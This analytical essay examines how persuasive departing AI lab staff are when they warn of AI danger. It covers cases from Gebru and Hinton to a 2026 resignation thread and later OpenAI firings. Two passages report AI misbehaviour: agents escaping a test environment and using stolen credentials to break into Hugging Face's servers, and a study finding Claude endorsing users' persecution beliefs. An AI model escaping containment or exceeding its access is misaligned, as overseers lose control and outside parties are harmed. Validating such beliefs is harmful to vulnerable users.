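It may matter whether the speaker goes against their own interest or only their group's. Earlier work had suggested that people put more trust in a speaker who takes an unexpected position, and so examine the arguments less. Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2002) argue in *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation* that this happens only when the position goes against the speaker's own interest. When it goes against only the group's interest, people are surprised and examine the arguments more closely. Lynas's case fits this quite well. He broke with other environmentalists, the clips didn't dwell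 on a personal loss, and his viewers seem to have responded to the arguments.

A former employee who gives up company shares to speak acts against their individual interest. If Petty and colleagues are right, people will trust that speaker more and check the reasoning less. That would be a problem when the speaker forecasts human extinction, because the speaker's honesty does little to show that the forecast is correct.

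Berinsky's work also raises a problem for conversion messages, because a convert repeats the old belief as part of the story. He found that repeating a rumour made people more likely to accept it, even weeks later and even when a strong correction came with it, apparently because familiar claims feel true. He describes a similar result for a US government flyer that listed myths about the flu vaccine next to the facts. Readers sorted myths from facts almost perfectly straight after reading it, but half an hour later they had started to remember myths as facts. Lynas's viewers gave their opinions within minutes, so nobody knows whether they would have remembered his arguments or his "myths" better.

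### How much of this applies to people who leave AI labs

None of these experiments had a former AI lab employee as the speaker, so applying them to resignation warnings takes some guesswork. The biggest difference is that many former employees aren't converts. People often join a lab's safety team because they already fear what AI could do and hope to make it safer. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, was writing about AI takeover before he joined OpenAI. When someone like that resigns, their belief hasn't changed. Geoffrey Hinton is closer to a convert, since he said in 2023 that he used to think AI smarter than people was decades away.

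Some former employees have changed their minds about the narrower question of whether their company can be trusted with the technology. Someone who joined a lab expecting it to be careful and left thinking it was reckless has a real conversion story, and can tell it much as Lynas did, by comparing what they expected with what they found. But that story is about the company, and it adds little to the case that AI could kill everyone, because the speaker already believed that when they joined.

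Readers may not distinguish people who changed their minds from people who held the same view all along. More than half of those who saw Lynas argue for GM crops thought he had changed his mind, though he never mentioned it. Readers could easily assume that someone who quits an AI company over safety was once an enthusiast too. That would give former employees who had been worried for years some of a convert's advantage, at least until a critic pointed out their earlier worries.

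The form of a resignation warning matters as well, though it need not be long. The 83-second clip of Lynas, about 200 words at a normal speaking pace, improved ratings of his arguments as much as the longer one did. Lynas used those words to answer four specific beliefs, whereas Mrinank Sharma's poetic resignation letter had a different purpose. If the Lynas result carries over, a former employee would do better to write "I used to think safety tests would catch this, and here is why I stopped" than to describe how hard it was to leave.

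Lynas also went from opposing a technology to supporting it, the opposite of most people who speak out after leaving a lab, and he moved towards the scientific consensus. Lyons and colleagues warn that messages about turning against something, or away from a consensus, might work differently. There isn't a consensus on extinction from AI for former lab employees to move towards.

The political experiments suggest that a more persuasive messenger than a safety researcher who resigns would be someone with a public record of dismissing the danger, such as an investor who had funded campaigns against AI regulation and now admitted to being wrong. This investor would be like a Republican who accepts climate science, whose view is surprising because the party's position is well known. The safety researcher is more like the climate scientist, who was less persuasive than the Republicans.

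An experiment could test this fairly cheaply. Researchers would show everyone the same warning and vary only one sentence of the speaker's biography. The speaker would be either a former employee or a professor, and would either have always been worried or have once thought the fears were silly. This would separate the effect of the job from the effect of changing one's mind. The experiment would mainly need a large sample. By the usual rule of thumb, detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 400 people per group, and detecting 0.1 takes about 1,600. The Lynas experiment had about 200 per group, enough to detect only differences of roughly 0.3 or more.

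## Public warnings by departing staff before September 2026

Until someone runs that experiment, the best evidence comes from people who left a technology company and publicly criticised it or its products. This evidence is skewed because people remember the cases that got attention. Others must have posted their worries when they left and been ignored, and no list includes them.

### Precedents at Google and Facebook

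Timnit Gebru, a researcher on bias in AI, was co-leading Google's Ethical AI team in 2020 when she co-wrote a paper on the environmental and social costs of large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots. Google's managers told her to withdraw the paper or take the Google authors' names off it. She set conditions for doing so and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google didn't meet them. Google replied that it accepted her resignation. Gebru has always called this a firing, and VentureBeat does too. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff the paper had not met the company's standard for publication. More than 2,000 employees signed a letter of protest. In February 2021, Google fired Margaret Mitchell, the team's founder, who had been looking into Gebru's dismissal. The company accused her of moving confidential files out of its systems.

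The paper contained no Google secrets. Much of its fame came from the conflict over Google's attempt to stop it. Otherwise, it might have been known only to specialists.

Frances Haugen, a product manager on Facebook's civic integrity team, took copies of tens of thousands of pages of internal documents when she left in May 2021. The Wall Street Journal built a series on them, including Facebook's own research on how Instagram affected teenage girls. Haugen then revealed her identity on *60 Minutes* and testified to a Senate subcommittee two days later. Facebook answered that she had worked there for less than two years, managed nobody and had never attended a decision-making meeting with top executives. This did little to discredit her, because her evidence was in documents that anyone could read and didn't depend on her rank. None of the people who left AI labs in the next five years and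 became known for their warnings released comparable evidence.

### Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google

Hinton was 75 when he left Google in May 2023, after ten years overseeing its research team in Toronto. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. The New York Times first reported his departure, and within days he also told the BBC and MIT Technology Review that machines might soon be more intelligent than people. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2023), he said he had "suddenly switched" his views on this.

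He didn't disclose anything about Google or accuse it of wrongdoing. According to DW, he denied leaving in order to criticise the company, which he said had "acted very responsibly". He left because he couldn't discuss AI safety freely while Google paid him. PC Gamer noted that he had not signed that spring's open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, since he didn't want to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had resigned.

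Hinton seems to have understood reporting bias. The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs?* quotes him as saying that he wanted to say good things about Google, and that they would be "much more credible" once he no longer worked there. Google had little to rebut, and Dean praised his work and wished him well.

Later that month Hinton signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and many professors signed it too. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, argues that Hinton's warning had no public backlash against AI to build on and so had to succeed on its own merits. That probably understates how seriously people took AI risk in 2023. The UK government held an international summit on AI safety that November, with loss of control on the agenda, though it is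 impossible to say how much Hinton contributed to this.

### The OpenAI departures of 2024

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, who returned within days under pressure from investors and staff. Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, had voted to remove him. Sutskever lost his board seat but remained an employee until May 2024, and then, as Fortune (2024) reported, founded a rival company, Safe Superintelligence. His exit is on most lists of safety resignations, including Lichtenberg's, but he issued no warning. In his farewell post, he said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial.

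Jan Leike issued a public warning after resigning as OpenAI's head of alignment. He had led its Superalignment team with Sutskever, which worked on how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. At first he posted only "I resigned" (Popular Science, *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*). Two days later he published a thread on X saying that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders for some time about the company's priorities and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Many headlines quoted the words "shiny products", including that of Goldman and Kahn (2024), *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*.

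Leike also said that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power for its research. Reporters could check this claim because OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. Five people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that Leike was right, and that the shortage had got worse after the fight over Altman's job.

OpenAI defended its safety practices, according to Silicon UK's *Former OpenAI Executive Raises Safety Concerns*. Altman thanked Leike and agreed that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team less than a year after announcing it, and before the end of May it set up a new safety committee that included Altman. Leike joined Anthropic the same month, so anything he has said about OpenAI since then has come from a competitor's employee.

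OpenAI had fired another member of the team, Leopold Aschenbrenner, that April, saying he had leaked information. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June, Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document on safety that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He thought the real cause of OpenAI's anger was a memo he had sent to the board about the company's weak security. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal.

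The same month, Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays. He argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible, that the labs' security was too poor to keep their secrets from China, and that the US government would have to get involved. He wrote that he had relied on public information, his own ideas and gossip, so his forecast contained very little inside information even though he had been an insider. The essays circulated widely in Silicon Valley and Washington. He didn't call for AI development to stop, and he later started an investment fund that bets on AI's progress.

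Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 on much better terms. He had been there for six years and was its senior adviser on readiness for AGI. He wrote in a post that neither OpenAI nor any other lab was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't ready either. He added that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. He left because he wanted to publish more freely and to be, and seem, less biased, and OpenAI wished him well. The company also broke up his team. He later founded a non-profit that promotes independent audits of AI labs.

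Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, also left that autumn but didn't announce it until January 2025. He posted that he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development and called the race to AGI a very risky gamble. The posts made headlines for a day or two. In October 2025 he published a narrower warning in the New York Times, arguing that OpenAI should show it had dealt with its chatbot's harm to some users' mental health before it allowed erotica. This essay was about a product that readers could use and a problem he had worked on.

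### Former employees as Senate witnesses

On 17 September 2024 a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing titled "Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives". Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, had also chaired Haugen's hearing. The witnesses were William Saunders, the former OpenAI engineer and the only one of the four who had helped build the company's technology; Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had fired in 2021; David Evan Harris, who had worked on election interference and responsible AI at Facebook; and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University. Toner had been on OpenAI's board when it fired Altman but had never been an employee.

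In July 2023, the same subcommittee had already heard from two academics, Bengio and Stuart Russell, and from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (Digital Watch, *US Senate Hearing on Oversight of AI*, 2023). Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, said he now wanted to hear from insiders because executives had made rosy predictions to the senators while holding a large financial interest in what they were saying. He said the new witnesses had seen the work firsthand and had less reason to promote it, so the senators could "start to test those promises" (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2024).

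He then read out Altman's earlier testimony that OpenAI tested every system extensively and brought in outside experts before releasing it, and asked Toner whether that was accurate in her experience. A professor could have said whether such testing was adequate in principle, but couldn't have said from experience whether OpenAI did it.

She said the company's activities could be described that way, but the real questions were how much testing was enough and who decided. When Hawley asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public, she said it depended on how fast its research progressed. She had serious concerns if the company's most aggressive predictions were right, and somewhat fewer if they weren't.

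Blumenthal read out part of Leike's thread and asked the witnesses whether they agreed with it, based on what they had seen themselves. Saunders said Leike had managed him for much of his time at OpenAI. Blumenthal also asked what the companies rewarded. Harris recalled that early in his time at Facebook, someone told him they avoided teams like his because the best such a team could hope for was that nothing happened, which doesn't look like an achievement in a performance review. Mitchell said the same problem kept safety staff in junior positions. In Hendrix's transcript, Saunders says OpenAI would tell customers a release date first and then fit the safety work into the time left. Outsiders rarely hear sworn testimony about everyday work inside these companies.

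Insiders were also limited in what they could say. Toner, for example, had confidentiality obligations. When asked for examples of safety rules giving way to money, she said there had now been enough public reporting to mention two: Microsoft's early launch of GPT-4 in India and the rushed launch of GPT-4o. As a board member she may have known about the Indian launch directly, but a listener couldn't tell how much of the press reports she was confirming from her own knowledge and how much she was only repeating.

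Many of the senators' questions did not require inside knowledge of AI companies. John Kennedy asked what watermarks on AI-generated images were for and what good a licensing system would do. Amy Klobuchar asked about faked videos of election candidates. When Blumenthal asked for predictions about human-level AI, the witnesses disagreed, even though they had all worked in the industry. Saunders said he had thought there was at least a 10% chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years. Mitchell said she didn't know what it would mean for an AI system to have human-level intelligence, and thought that building systems for specific tasks was a better aim. The headline of TechTarget's article, *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy*, mentioned the two OpenAI witnesses' fears but not the disagreement.

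### February 2026

Mrinank Sharma's last day at Anthropic was 9 February 2026. He had led its safeguards research team since the company set it up in 2025. His letter to colleagues, which he also posted on X, was warm about Anthropic. He wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", in himself, in the organisation and in society, but he did not name any decision, product or person.

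Sharma's letter gave half a sentence to something more concrete, a study he had co-written and released the previous week. Michelle Hawley's *A 'World in Peril'* (2026) describes the study, which was based on 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. It found cases where Claude had endorsed users' beliefs that others were persecuting them, and others where it had written personal messages that people seemed to send word for word.

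The press covered the letter anyway, and much of the coverage was unkind. The Independent's *AI safety expert quits Anthropic* reported his plan to write poetry and "become invisible". PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* raised the question of whether his shares had just vested, and quoted an X user who called the AI safety resignation letter "a distinct literary genre". Anthropic told CNN (2026) that it was grateful for his research, but that he was neither its head of safety nor in charge of its wider safeguards. Facebook had played down Haugen's job in the same way. Anthropic's response was more justified, because some headlines had overstated his role and he had given readers little reason to trust his warning besides his position.

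Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned on the same day, in the week the company began testing adverts in ChatGPT. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) says she had spent two years helping to shape how OpenAI built and priced its models. She made her case in a New York Times essay whose headline compared OpenAI's mistakes to Facebook's. She argued that people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, marriages and religious doubts because they thought it had no ulterior motive, and that advertising would give the company a reason to use this information to manipulate them.

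OpenAI had promised to keep adverts separate from the chatbot's answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*, Hitzig expected the first adverts to follow that rule but doubted that later ones would. She also proposed alternatives, such as using revenue from business customers to fund everyone else's access. Her essay is a good model of a warning that reveals hardly any secrets. It concerns a decision anyone can look up, and readers will be able to check her prediction. OpenAI did not immediately reply to CNN.

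On 10 February, the day before Hitzig's essay appeared, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". Dismissals are hard for an audience to interpret because the employee can say she was fired for her criticism, and the company can attribute that criticism to resentment over the firing.

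CNN described the departures as a wave, along with those of two co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose reasons were unknown. Grouping them made the story bigger, but Sharma, Hitzig and Beiermeister had quite different concerns. The most widely read AI warning that week came from Matt Shumer, who was not a lab employee but runs the AI company HyperWrite. His post on AI and jobs got 56 million views in 36 hours, according to Axios. Sharma's letter got about 1 million in 48 hours, by Lichtenberg's figures, and Leike's thread had got 6.1 million.

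### Which warnings people remembered

A rough measure of lasting attention is which former employees later writers mention when someone new resigns. The table uses three such lists from 2026: CNN's article, the X post quoted by PC Gamer, and Lichtenberg's comparison. Only Lichtenberg's list is late enough to measure lasting attention to Sharma and Hitzig. The other columns are judgements, and some are debatable.

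| Person | Famous beforehand | Specific allegation | Backed by colleagues | Clash with a known executive | Lists naming them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Yes | No | No | No | 2 of 3 |
| Sutskever | Yes, in the field | No | Left with Leike | Yes, Altman | 2 of 3 |
| Leike | In the field | Yes, computing power | Yes | Yes, Altman | 2 of 3 |
| Aschenbrenner | No | Yes, weak security | Later, by Saunders | With the company | 0 of 3 |
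| Brundage | In the field | No | No | No | 0 of 3 |
| Adler | No | Not at first | No | No | 0 of 3 |
| Sharma | No | No | No | No | 1 of 1 |
| Hitzig | No | Yes, adverts | No | No | 0 of 1 |

Writers tend to remember departing staff who were famous and had fought with Altman. Making a specific allegation doesn't seem to be enough, since none of the lists mentions Aschenbrenner or Hitzig, who each made one. The clearest example is Sutskever, who made no public complaint but is remembered as part of the safety exodus because he was famous and had tried to remove Altman.

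Specific claims matter in a different way, because other people can act on them. Reporters could ask Leike's colleagues about computing power, and four months later Blumenthal could put Leike's complaints to witnesses. Sharma's letter was less specific, so people could do little with it except quote or mock it.

Warning as a group also adds credibility, though mostly when the members describe the same problem. The thirteen people who signed the June 2024 "Right to Warn" letter made a shared demand, and one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, also had his own story of refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement.

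These features are hard to separate. Leike and Sutskever left the same team in the same week after the same boardroom fight, so they are closer to one case than two. Six of the eight people in the table worked at OpenAI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, also observes that most such criticism had been aimed at OpenAI, while Anthropic had largely escaped it. OpenAI may have given its staff more to complain about, but it also made the best-known chatbot and had the best-known chief executive, which would make any complaint about it bigger news.

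Hinton's case is the hardest to learn from because he was not only a former employee but also a Turing Award winner, a professor and a man who had changed his mind about his life's work. In 2024 he also won the Nobel Prize in Physics. Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, had signed the pause letter weeks before Hinton resigned, but he was a university professor with no comparable job to give up. If Hinton's warning made more news, leaving Google may be part of the reason, since a resignation is usually more newsworthy than a professor's opinion. But Hinton was also more famous to begin with. LeCun, who shared the same Turing Award and worked at Meta, thought the fears were overblown, so neither the award nor a job in industry determined what the three men believed.

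Saunders is better evidence that having worked at an AI lab itself gives a person credibility. He had no prize or public profile, and had been one of many engineers at OpenAI. Senators would hardly have asked him to testify about AGI if he had not worked there.

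## Jacob Coxon's resignation and its aftermath

Jacob Coxon was even less well known than Saunders. He was 27 and British, had studied mathematics, and worked on pretraining, the stage in which a new model learns from a huge amount of text. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Singularity Paradox*, he had never spoken publicly about his fears of AI before the post that made him famous, which was his first on X.

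### The resignation thread

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Coxon posted a thread of seven messages. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprints it in full. Coxon said he had resigned from Anthropic that day, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, because both were racing towards "self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that is far smarter than people and can make itself smarter still. Most reports quoted a line from his third message, which said that AI's own builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of 2030. He added that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but admit in private that they are afraid.

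Coxon then explained why people who believe this keep building. He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped the stakes. He wrote that people at Anthropic had, but felt they must get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that shouldn't be launched from a private company's Slack. He was optimistic that American labs could agree to slow down, though he thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. He ended the thread by asking other lab researchers to consider whether to "call for different conditions".

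Nearly all of this is judgement or forecast. The main factual claim is about what other insiders believe, and Coxon gave no documents or incidents to back it up. He told TIME (*He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*) that no single breakthrough had made him leave. He had concluded that progress was speeding up and wasn't under control.

The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his thread went up, according to paddo's (2026) blog post *I Agree With Jacob*, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. Sceptics saw a coordinated campaign, but paddo replies that this was an ordinary press embargo, which anyone leaving with a message would arrange. In the interview, which Queally (2026) quotes, Coxon said he had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. He found its efforts earnest, but came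 to think that no company could develop this kind of AI responsibly.

More interviews followed within two days, including one with Anderson Cooper on CNN. Forlini (2026) reported in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that the singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously. Forlini, who covers AI, also saw the thread in a group chat of reporters who don't write about technology. She had never seen that happen with an AI warning before.

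### His time at Anthropic and the shares he gave up

Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for only four months. Staff there must stay six months before any of their shares vest, so he left with none. TechSpot (2026) reports that he moved from OpenAI in July 2026, which would mean ten weeks at Anthropic at most and contradicts his account. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, blames some of the false claims about Coxon's tenure on what may have been an inaccurate AI-generated profile. On either account, Coxon spent most of the three years at OpenAI, and his description of Anthropic is based on a few months there.

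Coxon made a financial sacrifice by resigning when he did. Anthropic had filed to go public, and Nolan reports that the listing could come as early as mid-October at a valuation approaching $2 trillion. If Coxon had waited two months, he could have left with his first shares and posted the same thread. That makes it hard to argue that he didn't mean what he said.

Coxon told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", but he still has shares in OpenAI. People who see warnings about AI risk as marketing could answer that he might still gain from a higher OpenAI valuation. If his warnings frighten investors away instead, they hurt a company he partly owns.

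### Public agreement from colleagues

Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied within hours that Coxon was "correct". In the same post, he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, posting in a personal capacity, said that companies kept going because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. According to Nolan, Marks added that researchers had no reliable way of aligning these systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

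Only two current Anthropic employees had backed Coxon, although some accounts add Joe Benton as a third. Lichtenberg calls Benton an Anthropic safety researcher and quotes his view that the thread was "broadly accurate". But Benton (2026) says in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that he had left about two weeks earlier and was going to join METR, the non-profit evaluator.

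Benton, who had worked under Hubinger, wrote that Hubinger meant what he said about the 10%, having worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before there was money in language models. This is good evidence that Hubinger was sincere, though not that the 10% figure is accurate.

Hubinger's estimate also covers a longer period than Coxon's warning. It runs to 2036, while Coxon wrote about the end of the decade, a little over four years away. Someone could put the risk at 10% over ten years and think most of it falls after 2030. Neither man wrote that there was "a 10% chance by 2030", though many readers will have come away with that impression.

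The replies supported Coxon's claim about what insiders believe. Marcus, a critic of AI companies who thinks extinction by 2030 is a fantasy, still valued the thread for showing how people at the two labs think, and he believed Coxon was in a position to know. But Hubinger and Marks both work on safety, and people who choose that work tend to be worried already, so their agreement is weaker evidence of what the engineers who make models more capable believe. Nolan compares Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of it. The survey set no deadline, so Hubinger's estimate, which covers only ten years, is considerably more pessimistic.

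The chief executive, Dario Amodei, also agreed with Coxon in part. On 12 September he published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", and the next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". As paddo observes, they agreed about the danger but not the remedy. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

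### What the view counts measure

Coxon's thread got far more views than any earlier resignation warning. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* gives its view count after about a day and a half, and other reporters noted the count at different times. The table compares these figures with those for earlier posts, including Matt Shumer's February essay on AI and jobs.

| Post | Views | Time of count | Source |
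|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | 6.1 million | Not stated | Lichtenberg |
| Sharma, February 2026 | About 1 million | 48 hours | Lichtenberg |
| Shumer, February 2026 | 56 million | 36 hours | Axios |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Over 90 million | Under 24 hours | TIME |
| | 142 million | About 36 hours | Axios |
| | Over 150 million | About 2 days | Forlini |
| | 169 million | 5 days | paddo |

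Coxon's view counts are reliable because several reporters recorded them separately and they rise plausibly over time. The figures for Leike and Sharma are weaker because both come from Lichtenberg's article in Fortune, which discloses that its journalists used generative AI as a research tool and that an editor checked the result. Paddo gives nearly the same figures but also cites that article, so it may not be an independent source. But Coxon's post had about 28 times as many views as Leike's and, after two days, about 150 times as many as Sharma's, so an error by a factor of two or three in either figure would barely affect the comparison.

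More surprisingly, Coxon's reach at 36 hours was only two and a half times Shumer's. Shumer wasn't leaving a lab, had no colleagues confirming inside information and gave up no shares. A warning about AI could already reach tens of millions of screens in February 2026 without any of these, so "28 times Leike" makes Coxon's case look more exceptional than it was.

A view on X means the post appeared on someone's screen. One person can produce several views, and many people scroll past without reading. AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) says that the posts "reached more than 100 million people overnight", which counts views as people. The 169 million views were also of the first message, which announced the resignation. The line about AI killing everyone came two messages later, and some people who saw the first won't have read that far.

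Liking or reposting a post takes a little more effort than viewing it. By 13 September the post had 790,000 likes and 164,000 reposts, or roughly one like for every 214 views and one repost for every 1,030. Even so, people can like a post to support someone who quit his job even if they don't accept his forecast. View counts also depend on X's recommendation system, which may have changed a lot since Leike resigned. They measure attention on one platform reasonably well, but not trust or persuasion.

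### Why this warning spread further

Seniority can't be the main reason. Hinton and Leike were both far more prominent, while Axios called Coxon a "low-level" employee of four months. Marcus fairly objects that Coxon had previously spent over two years on a technical team at OpenAI, but he hadn't led anything comparable to Leike's team.

Paddo thinks the thread spread because current staff confirmed it. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found their replies more shocking than the resignation. Psychology offers some support for Paddo's view, since people don't expect employees to say such things about their current employer. The replies also came early enough to help the thread spread. But colleagues are more likely to respond to a post that is already spreading, so the thread's spread probably prompted some of the replies. An hourly record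 of views before and after Hubinger's reply would help separate the two effects.

A letter from July 2026 counts against paddo's explanation. More than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and co-founders of Anthropic, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Nolan puts the number of signatures at over 1,300 by September. If open agreement from current staff were enough, this letter should have been the bigger event. But it was a policy request, and its wording was much milder than "kill us all".

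Coxon's surrender of his shares can't explain most of the post's reach. He didn't mention it in the thread, and when Axios reported it on the evening of 9 September, the post already had over 115 million views, about two-thirds of its total on the 13th. The sacrifice may have made people who learned of it trust him more. Forlini, for example, counts it in his favour.

The Hugging Face break-in fits the timing better. That July, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed a similar but less serious escape by its own models, and the two announcements came about a week apart. When Leike and Sharma resigned, readers had to imagine AI getting out of control, but Coxon could refer to an incident that many readers had heard of. In his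 sixth message, he called it a warning shot.

Lichtenberg puts more weight on opposition to data centres, the buildings that house the computers used to train and run AI. Opinion trackers found that the public turned against them in February and March 2026, around the time Sharma resigned. By September they had become a serious political issue, and the governors of Texas, a Republican, and Pennsylvania, a Democrat, had both moved to pause or restrict building. But people mostly object to data centres because of electricity bills and the strain on local resources, and they can do so without believing that AI will kill anyone. The backlash may have made people readier to share an attack on AI companies, but it can't have been essential, given how well Shumer's post did in February.

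These background conditions also applied to other warnings that week. Just before Coxon's thread, Pachocki had published a blog post saying that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI and that he expected developers to slow down voluntarily. He was much more senior than Coxon, still worked at OpenAI and was writing for the same anxious public. Yet Coxon, in Axios' words, "drove the national conversation". This is probably the episode's best evidence that quitting attracts attention, but the comparison is imperfect because Coxon also wrote more bluntly and had a newspaper exclusive.

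The remaining explanation is that attention drew more attention. The economists Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, as Lichtenberg summarises them, describe an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, then repeat it, so others hear it more often. In a related process, an information cascade, people see that many others have accepted something and reasonably give their own judgement less weight. Either process can start almost by accident, depending, for example, on which accounts share a post first. Cascades can spread both true and false claims, so the size of the response doesn't show whether Coxon was right.

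Some cascade must have taken place, since a man with no earlier posts can't reach 90 million views in a day unless others pass his message on. But this explanation is hard to test, because it could fit almost any post that spread and gives little reason to expect that this one would. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called the episode a "preference cascade", a different process in which people who have been hiding an opinion see others express it and feel safe to do the same. Hubinger's and Marks's replies look like examples of this, and unlike further reposts, they added new testimony about what insiders think.

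The most likely explanation is that the break-in and the wider backlash had already made people receptive, and that a blunt message from someone who had just quit, launched with a newspaper interview and quickly endorsed by his colleagues, suited that audience well. How much each factor contributed is guesswork, because Coxon is a single case and Leike and Sharma differed from him in nearly all these respects at once.

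### The response in Washington and London

In February, Axios found that AI insiders' warnings received little attention in Congress, but in September several members responded within a day. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, said AI companies were in a "blind race to build a death machine first". Representative Ted Lieu, also a Democrat, renewed his push for an AI kill switch that both parties could support. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, and invited senators to a briefing the following week.

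Most of these politicians already wanted tighter rules. Sanders had proposed a moratorium on data centres and a ban on superintelligence, and paddo notes that he was already drafting the pause bill. Coxon's resignation gave them a better occasion to make their case, and Sanders used it to argue that "the very people building this technology" admitted the danger. Ted Cruz's reaction is more notable because he was one of the loudest Republican voices for beating China in the AI race. He called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed. If politicians are more persuasive when they go against their known position, his reaction may have persuaded more people than Sanders's.

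In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models, according to Lichtenberg. In his view, no earlier warning had drawn such a fast and bipartisan political response.

President Trump's administration, by contrast, wanted lighter regulation. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* reports that the week before Coxon resigned, US officials had won unanimous G20 support for guidelines calling for it. When asked about AI safety on the Friday before the thread, Trump had stressed the race with China. Senators risk little by making statements, and the ones Coxon prompted were mostly promises of action from people who didn't control the government.

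### Dismissals and a resignation at OpenAI

On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The Journal later named them as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", in a statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The company didn't say what the information was or who had received it.

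About a week later, the researchers responded with a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, which they also made public. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides. Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he had received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

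OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The letter said that how OpenAI had discussed the dismissals, internally and publicly, might already have made staff less willing to disagree openly about safety. It also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors work inside the company.

An outsider can't settle this without knowing what the three shared and what the rules allowed. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Someone can break a rule about confidential information while trying to help a safety investigation, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. As with Aschenbrenner and Beiermeister, anyone inclined to distrust either side can find a reason to.

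The order of events probably hurt the researchers, because for roughly a week readers had only OpenAI's account of a leak and nothing from the people it accused. Coxon had been able to choose the day, the newspaper and the wording of his departure, an advantage that people who resign have over people who get fired.

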